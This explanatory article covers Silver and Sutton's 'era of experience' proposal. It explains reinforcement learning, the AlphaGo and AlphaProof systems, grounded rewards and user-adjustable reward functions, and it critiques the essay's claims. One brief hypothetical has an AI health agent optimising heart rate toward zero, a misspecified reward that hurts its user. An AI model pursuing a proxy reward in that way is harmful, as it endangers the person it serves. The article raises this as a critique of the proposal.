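# David Silver on the Era of Experience: His 2025 DeepMind Podcast Interview and the Essay with Richard Sutton

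## The interview, the essay and the ideas they assume

The "era of experience" is the name David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed in 2025 for a coming period in which artificial intelligence would learn mostly from the results of its own actions, and much less from what people have written. They argue that today's AI systems got nearly all their knowledge from human text and human judgment, which cannot take them far past what humans already know. The way forward, in their view, is to let AI systems try things and learn from what happens.

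Silver was then vice president of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Silver had led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He has since cofounded Ineffable Intelligence, a startup valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton is one of the founders of RL. He published one of its basic methods in 1988 and wrote a standard textbook on it with Andrew Barto. He also won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and Silver was once his doctoral student, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

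### The episode and the essay

Silver made the case on 10 April 2025 in Google DeepMind's *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025), an episode of the company's podcast. The episode runs for about 50 minutes and is hosted by the science presenter Hannah Fry. DeepMind commissions the series and Silver is one of the company's executives, so the interview is unlikely to be adversarial.

According to the published timestamps, Silver gets to the era of experience at 1:50. He and Fry discuss AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, from 3:45 and Move 37, an AlphaGo move from 2016 that startled human experts, from 10:19. RL and human feedback start at 15:20 and take nine minutes, the longest segment. Next come AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems (24:30), the Mathematical Olympiads (29:50) and "experience based methods" (35:00). Fry gives her own reflections at 42:56, and Fan Hui, the professional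 Go player who lost to an early AlphaGo in 2015, joins for the last six minutes. About 22 of the 50 minutes go to games and mathematics, where a computer can check with certainty whether it has won or whether a proof is correct, and eight go to experience-based methods in general.

Silver also talked about safety, saying he does not want to claim "that we have the answers". In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025), a researcher who works on keeping RL agents under control, transcribes part of that passage, then argues against the answers Silver did offer.

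Next to the video, DeepMind linked what it called a position paper, Silver and Sutton's essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The essay is a preprint of a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, an MIT Press book edited by George Konidaris. The book had still not appeared in May 2026, when Rust (2026) wrote about the chapter in *The Shape of the Ask*. The essay runs about eight pages before the references and reports no new experiment. It describes the agents Silver and Sutton expect. Such an agent would have one long stream of experience instead of many short chats, act on the world through more channels than dialogue, get its rewards from the world, and plan or reason in ways that need not resemble human thought.

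Silver wrote the essay with Sutton but was interviewed alone, and his tone has varied between sources. He and Sutton write that the transition "may have already started" and, later in the essay, that it is imminent. By November 2025, Silver was calling it "inevitable" in the abstract of *The Era of Experience*, a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge (Silver, 2025).

### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

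A small cleaning robot in a corridor can illustrate the parts of RL. The corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5, with a charger on square 5. The robot is the *agent* and the corridor is its *environment*. Its possible *actions* are a step left and a step right. Its *observation* is the number of the square it stands on, and it isn't told where the charger is. After each step it receives a *reward*, which the designer has set at −1, plus 10 if the step reaches the charger.

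At first, the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose its next action, amounts to tossing a coin. Eventually it reaches square 5 by chance and collects the 10, which gives it something to learn from. It then has to work out which of its earlier steps deserve the credit. This is hard because every one of them lost it a point and most brought no visible benefit.

This is the job of the *value function*, the agent's learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. A robot that walks straight to the charger will collect 9 from square 4 (the 10, less 1 for the step), 8 from square 3, 7 from square 2 and 6 from square 1. Our robot does not start with these figures and has to build them up. Suppose its estimate for square 4 is already right, at 9, while its estimate for square 3 is still 0. It steps from 3 to 4 and pays 1. That one step is evidence that square 3 was worth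 about −1 + 9 = 8, so the robot moves its estimate part of the way there, let's say half:

V(3) ← V(3) + ½ × [−1 + V(4) − V(3)]

The estimate rises from 0 to 4, then to 6 on the next pass, then to 7, and so on toward 8. The policy also improves, because the robot can now prefer the neighboring square with the higher value. It should still sometimes try the other direction in case something better lies that way, which RL researchers call exploration. The update rule is a basic version of temporal difference learning, the method Sutton published in 1988. The method is attractive because the agent can learn from a single step, before it knows how the trip will end.

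Everything the robot learned came from *experience*, meaning data that it produced by acting and observing what followed. Silver and Sutton define RL in much the same way in a footnote, but they add that the adaptation may happen by any means. It may change the weights, which are the numerical settings inside a neural network, or happen within a single session while the weights stay fixed. By this definition, a chatbot that runs code, reads the error message and fixes the bug is already doing a little RL, although it won't retain what it learned in the next conversation. Such a broad definition makes it easier for the forecast to come true.

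### How a language model learns

Training for a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, begins differently. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of human text through a neural network. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the word the human author wrote slightly more probable. This stage involves no reward and no exploration.

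Byrnes points to an easily missed oddity of pretraining: it turns an observation directly into a behavior. If the text has an "a" in a certain place, the model learns to produce an "a" there. RL agents do not work like this. The corridor robot could learn facts about the corridor by watching another robot walk to the charger, but it would have no reason to go anywhere until it had been rewarded for doing so.

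A model fresh from pretraining continues text and is not much use as an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples written by human experts, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same question and pick the best. Usually, a second network learns to predict those choices, and its prediction serves as the reward while an RL algorithm adjusts the language model. RLHF has an agent, a policy and a reward, so it is a form of RL, but the reward comes from people's opinions of the answer. In the corridor example, a supervisor would judge whether the robot's first step looks sensible without checking whether the robot reached the charger. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement". They would replace much of it with grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action, as an exam result does for a tutor.

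They also think RLHF let the field neglect most of the classical reinforcement learning methods, because human judgments replaced the machine's own estimates of value and training on so much human text reduced the need for exploration.

This picture of pretraining followed by RLHF was already somewhat out of date in April 2025. By then, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had added RL on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's report as a sign of this change. Byrnes, writing that month, thought that LLMs' abilities still came overwhelmingly from pretraining. Both views can be right, because RL could have been growing in importance while still contributing much less than pretraining.

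### Three periods

Silver and Sutton divide this history into three periods and draw it as a curve whose height suggests how much of the field's effort and computing power goes into RL.

The curve rises during the era of simulation. Programs reached or passed human level at backgammon, Go, chess and poker through self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. Other RL systems learned to play Atari games or handle a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. These tasks had a simulator, where a failed attempt had almost no consequences, and an unambiguous reward. RL stalled when moving from these closed problems to open-ended ones in the real world, where there are many goals and nobody can say exactly what counts as success.

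In the era of human data, researchers got around that obstacle by training models to imitate human text, which contains examples of a vast range of tasks. The models became passable at them, and researchers largely dropped the older approach in favor of this breadth, so the curve falls. Silver and Sutton think that in doing so the field gave up an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero did when it found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. They expect the curve to rise again in the era of experience, with agents that combine this ability with the breadth of models trained on human data.

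This history is rough. Silver and Sutton label the drawing a sketch, and it isn't based on a count of papers or processors. The chart in The Decoder covers 2014 to 2024, but the backgammon program they place in the era of simulation dates from 1994. The scheme explains well why two RL researchers see the years of the chatbot boom as a productive detour.

### Is human data running out?

Silver and Sutton give two reasons why the second period should end, and either could fail without the other.

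One of the essay's arguments concerns the supply of human data. Silver and Sutton write that in mathematics, coding and science, most high-quality sources, meaning those that can still improve an already strong system, have been used up or soon will be. They add that progress from supervised learning on human data alone is "demonstrably slowing". The essay gives no figures and cites no study for either claim. The worry was common, though. The Decoder recalls that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, was already speaking of "peak data" in 2024. Silver and Sutton do not think developers can solve the problem by generating more text with a fixed procedure, because a learner that keeps improving would soon outgrow the results. They argue that experience has no such limit, because a stronger agent gets into new situations and so produces more instructive data.

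The other reason is that human data does not contain future discoveries, such as theorems nobody has proved or drugs nobody has made. More human data would not fix this, so the argument holds even if the supply turns out to be larger than they think. But the absence of a discovery from the data does not by itself show that a system trained on the data cannot make it. Mathematicians also learn from books that do not contain the new theorems some of them go on to prove. The argument therefore depends on a further premise, that imitation teaches a system to repeat what people know but not to go beyond it.

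The essay is inconsistent about this premise. In its opening pages Silver and Sutton say only that imitating humans "in isolation" has not reached superhuman intelligence across many important topics, and likely cannot. This claim is compatible with the success of systems that start from human data and then learn from experience, such as AlphaProof, their leading example, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and went on to generate a hundred million more. They add in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are a large part of that experience. Yet several pages later they write, without qualification, that agents trained by RL that relies on human judgment "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The earlier claim, that human data is not enough on its own, is much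 easier to defend.

Speaking on his own, Silver has made a different argument. At the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in September 2025, he said that giving a system existing human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which for him is how a machine can learn to solve problems for itself. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports that he then played a sped-up video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down. This argument is about what the science of AI should explain, and someone could accept it while still believing that human data will last for decades.

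The example of the baby also suggests an objection. Rust, who writes from the standpoint of psychology, replies that the world is too large and dense for any finite mind to take in, so intelligence depends on knowing what to ignore. Children learn this from other people, by following a look or a pointing hand. If he is right, human data gives an agent both a head start on facts and guidance about what is worth observing. Silver and Sutton's example of the dog is compatible with this, but they do not say how much of that guidance an agent would need.

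### The bitter lesson

The essay builds on "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay Sutton published in 2019 that became one of the most influential texts in AI research. As The Decoder summarizes it, researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, but the general methods of learning and search, which improve as computing power grows, keep outperforming them. The lesson is bitter because researchers worked hard to add expertise that ends up mattering little.

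The training method of language models fits the lesson, since it is about as general as a method can be and has improved with every increase in computing power, but the material they learn from is entirely human knowledge. Sutton thinks they violate the lesson. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), whose full title has him calling LLMs a dead end, he says that the method that scales is to try things and see what works, and that "no one has to tell you". The host, Dwarkesh Patel, restates the complaint as being that a finished LLM does not keep learning as it works, however large it is. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company Sutton has founded with a former student, he credits LLMs with about a quarter of intelligence.

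## What AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof showed

Silver's evidence comes mainly from systems he helped to build at DeepMind. The first of them, AlphaGo, started by copying human players. Google DeepMind's description of the podcast episode credits both AlphaGo and AlphaZero with passing human ability "without prior human knowledge", but this is right only for AlphaZero.

### AlphaGo and move 37

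In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A player who completely surrounds an opposing group removes it from the board. The rules are simple, but for decades computer programs played the game badly. In *David Silver*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast recorded shortly before the pandemic, Silver recalls that around 2000 the strongest Go program lost to a nine-year-old despite being given nine free moves. The main difficulty was judging a position. A good player can look at a half-finished board and sense who is winning, but nobody knew how to make a computer do the same.

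For his doctorate, Silver wrote a Go program that played against itself and learned which patterns of stones tended to go with winning. It became good enough to beat him. He preferred this to programming in expert knowledge because a program that learns by trial and error can check what it has learned without relying on human experts.

AlphaGo was a compromise between the two approaches. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it with RL. DeepMind also trained a value network to predict the winner of games the policy network played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks in a search. The policy network picked out the moves worth considering, and the value network helped to judge the resulting positions. This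 program beat Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

Move 37 came in the second game against Lee. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's on the fourth, a move that conventional wisdom said would give away too much territory. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's policy network estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000, but its search selected the move, and AlphaGo won the game. The move is the most famous example of a machine going beyond human knowledge, though AlphaGo had started by learning from human games and went beyond them through self-play and search.

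### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, learned without human games. Its single network takes a position as input and outputs a probability *p* for every possible move and an estimate *v* of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play into the future. At every position along the line, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

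Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, and Q is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions those simulations reached. The search therefore favors moves with a high P at first, but a move it has already tried many times needs good evaluations to keep being chosen. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result is added to the averages for all the moves that led there.

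The program then chooses its move according to how many simulations went through each option. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. Every position in the game now supplies two lessons for the network: which moves the search preferred (π) and who won (*z*, which is +1 or −1). Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

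The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the last penalizes large weights.

Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 5% and rated the position at 0.2, a slight advantage. The search then sent 960 of its 1,600 simulations through that move, and the player went on to win. Training pushes the move's probability up toward 60% and the rating up toward 1. The next search starts from better hunches, so it finds better moves, which become better lessons. (The corridor robot learned from its own estimate one step ahead. AlphaGo Zero waits for the final result.)

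All of this depends on the search playing better than the network that guides it, and in Go it plays much better. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the finished AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. Without search, its network scored 3,055, a little below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

### The matches and what they measured

A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Their program, AlphaZero, kept the loop but dropped a trick that relied on the symmetry of the Go board. It used the same network design for all three games but was trained separately for each.

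| Program | Training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days, 4.9 million games | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days, 29 million games | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | Won 61% |

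Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs whose designers had built in extensive expert knowledge. AlphaZero's short training times are a bit misleading, because 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating the self-play games. But it beat Stockfish while examining far fewer chess positions, about 60,000 a second compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

The 100–0 score made the headlines, but it is weak evidence that AIs do better without human expertise, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues tested two changes to the network's design and found that each was worth about 600 Elo points. Taken at face value, a lead of 1,200 points means winning 999 games in 1,000, so the new design alone could have produced a nearly perfect score. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that AIs based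 on RL can do "much better than those that rely on human expertise". That may still be true, but this match doesn't establish it.

In a less famous experiment in the same paper, DeepMind trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict expert moves from games on an internet Go server. It picked the expert's move 60.4% of the time on positions it had not seen, better than any earlier published system. It also predicted the results of professional games better than the self-taught network did. But the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Predicting expert moves is a different skill from playing Go well, and a program that imitates experts closely will also copy their mistakes.

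The copy received no RL after learning from human games, however. The experiment therefore compares imitation alone with self-play alone, and supports the essay's qualified claim that imitation "in isolation" is not enough. AlphaGo Master learned first from human games and then by self-play, which is closer to how developers train language models today. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero. Starting from human games may have held Master back, but Master also relied on hand-designed inputs and an older way of evaluating positions. The match therefore can't settle whether the human games hurt, but it does show that they were unnecessary in Go.

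On its own, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including standard corner sequences, some of which it later dropped in favor of new ones. Only late in training did it learn about ladders, chases in which one player keeps threatening to capture a fleeing group, which human beginners learn early.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof turns mathematics into a one-player game. It works in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The position is the unfinished proof, a move is the next step, and the program wins when Lean accepts the completed proof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. *DeepMind’s latest* (Krywko, 2025) reports that AlphaProof received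 a reward for each statement it proved or disproved and a penalty for each step, which encouraged short proofs. Its network also had to choose where to search, which was harder than in Go, where a player never has more than 362 options.

In Go, self-play provides an opponent of exactly the right strength, but a theorem prover has no opponent and needs a supply of problems. Few existed in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practice by trying to prove or disprove them. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations of the problem and trained on those until it could solve the original.

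Silver and Sutton say AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press summary of the later *Nature* paper by Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, gives 80 million translated statements. The number of statements can differ from the number of proofs, since AlphaProof could fail on a statement or find several proofs of it. The two figures are therefore compatible, but the 80 million figure does not confirm the hundred million.

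The essay also understates the human contribution to AlphaProof. It mentions the hundred thousand human proofs that AlphaProof started from, but not the pretraining of the language model or the million problems that people had written. Most of the problems for which AlphaProof generated its own proofs came from people.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six, which DeepMind says only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof was the first program to win a medal. Its own 21 points were enough for bronze. People had translated the problems into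 Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Krywko reports that each problem took many AI chips, doing the equivalent of hundreds of days of work by one chip.

DiscoRL applies the same idea to the learning algorithm. People wrote the rule that the systems above use to turn experience into changes in the network, but in DiscoRL a second network produces that rule. Many agents learn by following the rule in different environments, and the system adjusts it so that they collect more reward. In the abstract for his Cambridge talk, Silver says that the system discovered RL algorithms "better than any designed by humans". DeepMind's tests used video games and other simulated tasks, so it is safest to apply his claim only to those. People still chose the environments and designed the process that improved the rule.

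### Rules, free trials and blind spots

These successes may not carry over fully to the rest of the world, because AlphaGo Zero had several advantages that most learners lack, starting with knowledge of the rules. Harris mistakenly writes that AlphaZero learned Go without anyone teaching it the rules. Perfect knowledge of the rules comes first in the AlphaGo Zero paper's list of what the program received. Its search used the rules to work out where each move would lead and to score finished games. A program doesn't always need to be given the rules, since MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to predict the consequences of its moves. But MuZero still received the results of real games.

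Failure also had almost no consequences. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games to itself in a few weeks. The particle physicist Kyle Cranmer, who appeared on a panel with Silver in September 2025, expected RL to work well where trials are fast and practically free, and noted that experiments on physical systems take time and money. Another panelist, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, described steering the proton beams at CERN's collider, where one error could melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that RL suits areas where an agent can learn from small mistakes before it makes a big one. Even a perfect simulator helps only if someone can define success, which is often the hard part outside games and formal proofs.

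Superhuman Go programs also have weaknesses within Go itself. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a publicly available superhuman Go program that learned largely by self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it was not good at Go in general. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring, which KataGo failed to defend in time. A strong human amateur learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs, and KataGo remained vulnerable after its developers trained it on such positions.

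KataGo is still a strong player, but a program learns from self-play mostly about the positions that it and its copies tend to reach. It can be superhuman in those positions and still make beginner's errors elsewhere. The result counts against the idea that experience automatically corrects mistakes. However, the attacker was also an RL agent, so a different kind of experience exposed the flaw.

### The proofs of 2026

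When the essay came out, AlphaProof was the best example of an AI going beyond existing proofs, and it had done so on contest problems with known answers. Language models have since proved new results.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, May 2026) reported that an agent combining a language model with Lean had solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. A much simpler agent, which had the model write a proof, checked it with Lean and tried again if it failed, solved the same nine but cost more to run on the hardest ones. Under Silver and Sutton's broad definition of RL, even that loop counts as learning from experience.

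On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger set of results, covering 372 open problems, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an "internal frontier model". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) relays OpenAI's own tally, in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems, fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, far less than AlphaProof's days of search. Much of the ability must already have been in the model when it started on a problem.

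Then in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's language model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was in Lean, and checking it took less than 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *Math*. The Clay Institute has not decided who should get its $1 million prize for a proof, because the prize rules predate AI.

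These results are evidence against the idea that AI must abandon human data to discover anything new. The biggest mathematical discoveries by AI so far have come from models that combine pretraining on human text with RL, and no system that started from nothing, as AlphaZero did, has produced anything comparable in mathematics. The proofs are consistent with the essay's more careful claim that human data is not enough by itself. They don't confirm it, because the models had both kinds of training, so we can't tell what either would have achieved alone.

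The companies have not published how much pretraining and RL each contributed to the 2026 proofs. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, along with short summaries of the model's attempts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed how it divided computing power between pretraining and RL, which problems and rewards the RL used, or how well the same model would do on open problems without RL. Silver could reasonably credit the RL, but someone who shares Byrnes's 2025 view that language models owe most of their ability to pretraining could reply that RL mainly taught the model to use what it had already absorbed. For Go, DeepMind trained the same network once on human games and once by RL, then had the two versions play each other. Nobody has published an equivalent test for the models behind the 2026 proofs.

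## How rewards from the environment would replace human ratings

Most real tasks, such as giving medical advice or teaching a language, have nothing like Lean to check the result, but Silver and Sutton's proposal still requires grounded rewards for them.

### The trouble with rating answers in advance

Silver and Sutton object that human raters score an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the score measures how good the answer looks. If an agent finds a strategy that works better than it looks, the rater marks it down and training makes the agent less likely to use it. Silver and Sutton call the result an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. If AlphaGo's reward had been a professional's opinion of each move, training would probably have discouraged moves like move 37.

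People can often recognize a good answer that they could not have written, so an agent that learns from human ratings can become better than its raters at producing answers. But it gets no credit for an answer whose merit they miss. This limit is narrower than the essay's claim that such agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge.

A person can still provide a grounded reward by judging the consequences of an agent's actions after they occur. In Silver and Sutton's example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is describing a consequence of what the agent did, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts a good cake is prejudging it. They also count reports of tiredness after exercise or pain from a headache as grounded.

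Some of their other examples fit this test less neatly. They propose exam results as the reward for a language tutor, but examiners decided beforehand which questions show that someone knows Spanish, so the results also reflect the examiners' view of what is worth learning. Exam results are still better evidence than an expert's opinion of the lesson plan, because they depend on what the student learned.

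### Four properties of an experiential agent

Grounded rewards are one of four properties that Silver and Sutton expect of these agents, and they depend on the other three. First, the agent has to run long enough to observe the consequences of its actions. A chatbot aims only to give a good answer in the current conversation, while Silver and Sutton want agents to have a stream of experience that lasts for months or years. A health agent connected to a user's wearable devices could then recommend something with no immediate benefit and find out later whether it helped.

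The agent also has to do more than converse, or its actions will have few consequences to measure. When the essay came out, prototype agents could already run code and operate a computer through its screen. Silver and Sutton expect later agents to point telescopes and control robot arms in laboratories.

Finally, the agent would plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of its actions, including the reward. In Silver and Sutton's example, a health assistant predicts how recommending a local gym or a health podcast would affect the user's heart rate and sleep. When a prediction is wrong, the agent can correct the model. They think reasoning in human language alone is not enough, because an agent that learns to reason from human text also picks up human errors. An agent trained on text from 5,000 years ago, they write, might have explained a physical problem in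 terms of animism.

Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, told Sequoia Capital that the coding tool Cursor already updates its autocomplete model from users' behavior. But each update pools data from many people, so no individual user can teach it anything specific. In the same interview, Sutton said the field had no examples of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. That is too strong, since MuZero did so in board games and Atari. Javed narrowed the claim to models whose abstractions the system discovered for itself.

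### A reward function the user can adjust

Many numbers in the world could serve as rewards, and Silver and Sutton list dozens, including profit, exam results, energy consumption and likes. They also cite an argument, from an earlier paper they wrote with two colleagues, that maximizing even one such number might produce broad intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in a complicated world can take many skills. But an agent trained to maximize one fixed number would be hard to steer toward whatever its user wants.

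In the podcast interview, Silver proposed letting a person say what they want and having the system translate that into numbers it can optimize by itself. Fry gave the example of wanting to be healthier this year, which might translate into a combination of resting heart rate and body mass index. Silver agreed and added that the combination would change over time. The system might start with resting heart rate, then include anxiety after the user says it matters too. In this way, a very small amount of human data could support a vast amount of learning from experience. Fry pointed out that the lowest possible heart rate is zero, and Silver replied that human feedback could also correct that kind of mistake.

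The essay describes how a neural network could take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output one number, the reward. If the user's goal is "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and steps, and if it is "help me learn Spanish", the reward might be their exam result. The user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are, would adjust this network while the agent keeps learning.

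Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization and describe it only in words. In symbols, the agent's level could look like this:

π\*(θ) = argmax over π of E[ r_θ(h₁) + r_θ(h₂) + r_θ(h₃) + … ]

Here π is a policy, h₁, h₂ and so on are the agent's interactions up to each step, and r_θ is the reward function. E stands for the expected value, and argmax for the choice that makes it largest. The settings of the reward function are θ, which stood for the weights of the playing network in AlphaGo Zero's formula. The agent treats θ as given and looks for the policy that collects the most reward. The user's level chooses θ:

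θ\* = argmax over θ of E[ f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … ], when the agent follows π\*(θ)

Each f is a piece of user feedback, such as a satisfaction score. This feedback favors whichever reward function leads the agent to behave in a way the user likes, so the user never has to pick a policy.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that the user's feedback can also be seen as the agent's real reward, with r_θ as a tool the agent builds to earn more of it. On this view, the proposal keeps more of RLHF than the essay's rhetoric implies, because people still supply the ultimate reward. But they now judge results they have experienced, and the agent can learn from thousands of measurements between judgments.

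### The 2018 precedent

Google DeepMind listed one older technical paper beside the essay in the episode's resources. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, had a program adjust what it was trying to maximize while it was still learning. RL agents usually count later rewards for less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

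When γ is near 0, only the next reward counts, and distant rewards count more as γ approaches 1. Researchers normally set γ by hand, but Xu and colleagues let the program tune it, along with a second setting that controls how much the agent relies on its own value estimates.

Call these settings η and the agent's weights w. The agent plays for a while and updates its weights from w to w′, using the total that η defines. It then plays some more, and the program scores the updated agent on this new experience by a fixed standard, J. From the two stretches of play, the program estimates how a small change in η would have altered w′, and through w′ the score. It then moves η in the direction that raises J:

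η ← η + β × (dJ/dw′) × (dw′/dη)

The number β sets the size of the move. On 57 Atari games, the method beat the best earlier results.

Replacing J with user feedback and η with the settings of a reward function gives something close to the 2025 proposal. But Xu and colleagues tuned only two numbers, and the game scores behind J kept arriving over 200 million frames of play, whereas a health agent would have to tune a whole neural network from a few user remarks.

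They also ran into a problem that such an agent would face. When η changes, the value estimates the agent learned under the old η become inaccurate. They addressed this by feeding η into the agent's networks as an extra input, so that the agent learned what to expect under different settings. This is easy when η is two numbers but much harder when it is the weights of a large network.

### An illustrative example

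Suppose a user asks an agent for help getting fitter, and the agent compares two plans. Plan A is a hard run every morning before dawn, and plan B is an evening walk and an earlier bedtime. The scores below are invented and range from 0 to 1 for each signal.

| Signal | Plan A | Plan B | Weight at first | Weight after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate improvement | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
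| Sleep | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Steps | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Calm | 0.1 | 0.8 | not included | 0.4 |

At first plan A earns a reward of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72 and plan B earns 0.54, so the agent recommends the runs in plan A. After some weeks the user reports feeling anxious, so the system adds calm to the reward function and changes the weights. Plan A now earns 0.43 and plan B earns 0.67, so the agent switches to the walks in plan B. The user's remark changed the reward function, but the agent still picks the plan with the higher reward.

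But the user said only "I feel anxious", and the system had to turn that into four new weights. If it had given calm some weight and shrunk the other three in proportion, Plan B would have won only with a calm weight above about 0.2. A weight of 0.1 would also have been a reasonable response to one complaint, but the user would still have been running before dawn.

### What the proposal leaves open

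Silver and Sutton do not say who chooses the signals. The reward function can select only from what the agent can observe, and someone has to decide which devices and records the agent can access. In the example, nothing measured calm until the user complained. The system would have to find a sensor for it, infer it from conversation or keep asking the user. Someone also has to choose the initial reward function, before there is any feedback.

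Delayed rewards are another gap in the proposal because they are hard to trace to a particular action. If a resting heart rate falls in June, the cause could be the exercise plan from March, a new job or warmer weather. The problem is harder still in the essay's example of a science agent that might get its reward from measured carbon dioxide levels, since one laboratory's work this year will hardly affect them. RL usually handles this problem with a value function. Silver and Sutton expect researchers to revisit ways of estimating values from long streams of experience whose outcomes are not yet known, but the essay offers no method.

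The scheme is appealing because it would need only a small amount of human feedback, but neither the interview nor the essay gives an estimate of how much. The amount probably depends on how good the reward function is before the user says anything. A network that has already learned a lot about people could infer what "anxious" implies, but it would most likely have learned that from human data.

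### Learning when nothing keeps score

Other researchers have been testing more modest ways to learn from experience. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that many environments give no usable reward. For example, a website may accept a form without indicating whether each entry was right. The agents in the paper therefore learn from what happens after they act, without a reward.

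Zhang and colleagues begin with expert demonstrations of a task. At each step, the language model proposes several actions that differ from the expert's, tries them and records the results, such as an error message. They use these records in two ways. In implicit world modeling, the model learns to predict the result of each action, then trains on the expert's actions as usual. In self-reflection, the model compares the results, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and trains on both the explanation and that action.

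They tested three small models in eight environments, and both methods beat plain imitation of the experts every time. These are the success rates for the largest of the three, with 8 billion parameters, in four of the environments:

| Environment | Imitation only | World modeling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
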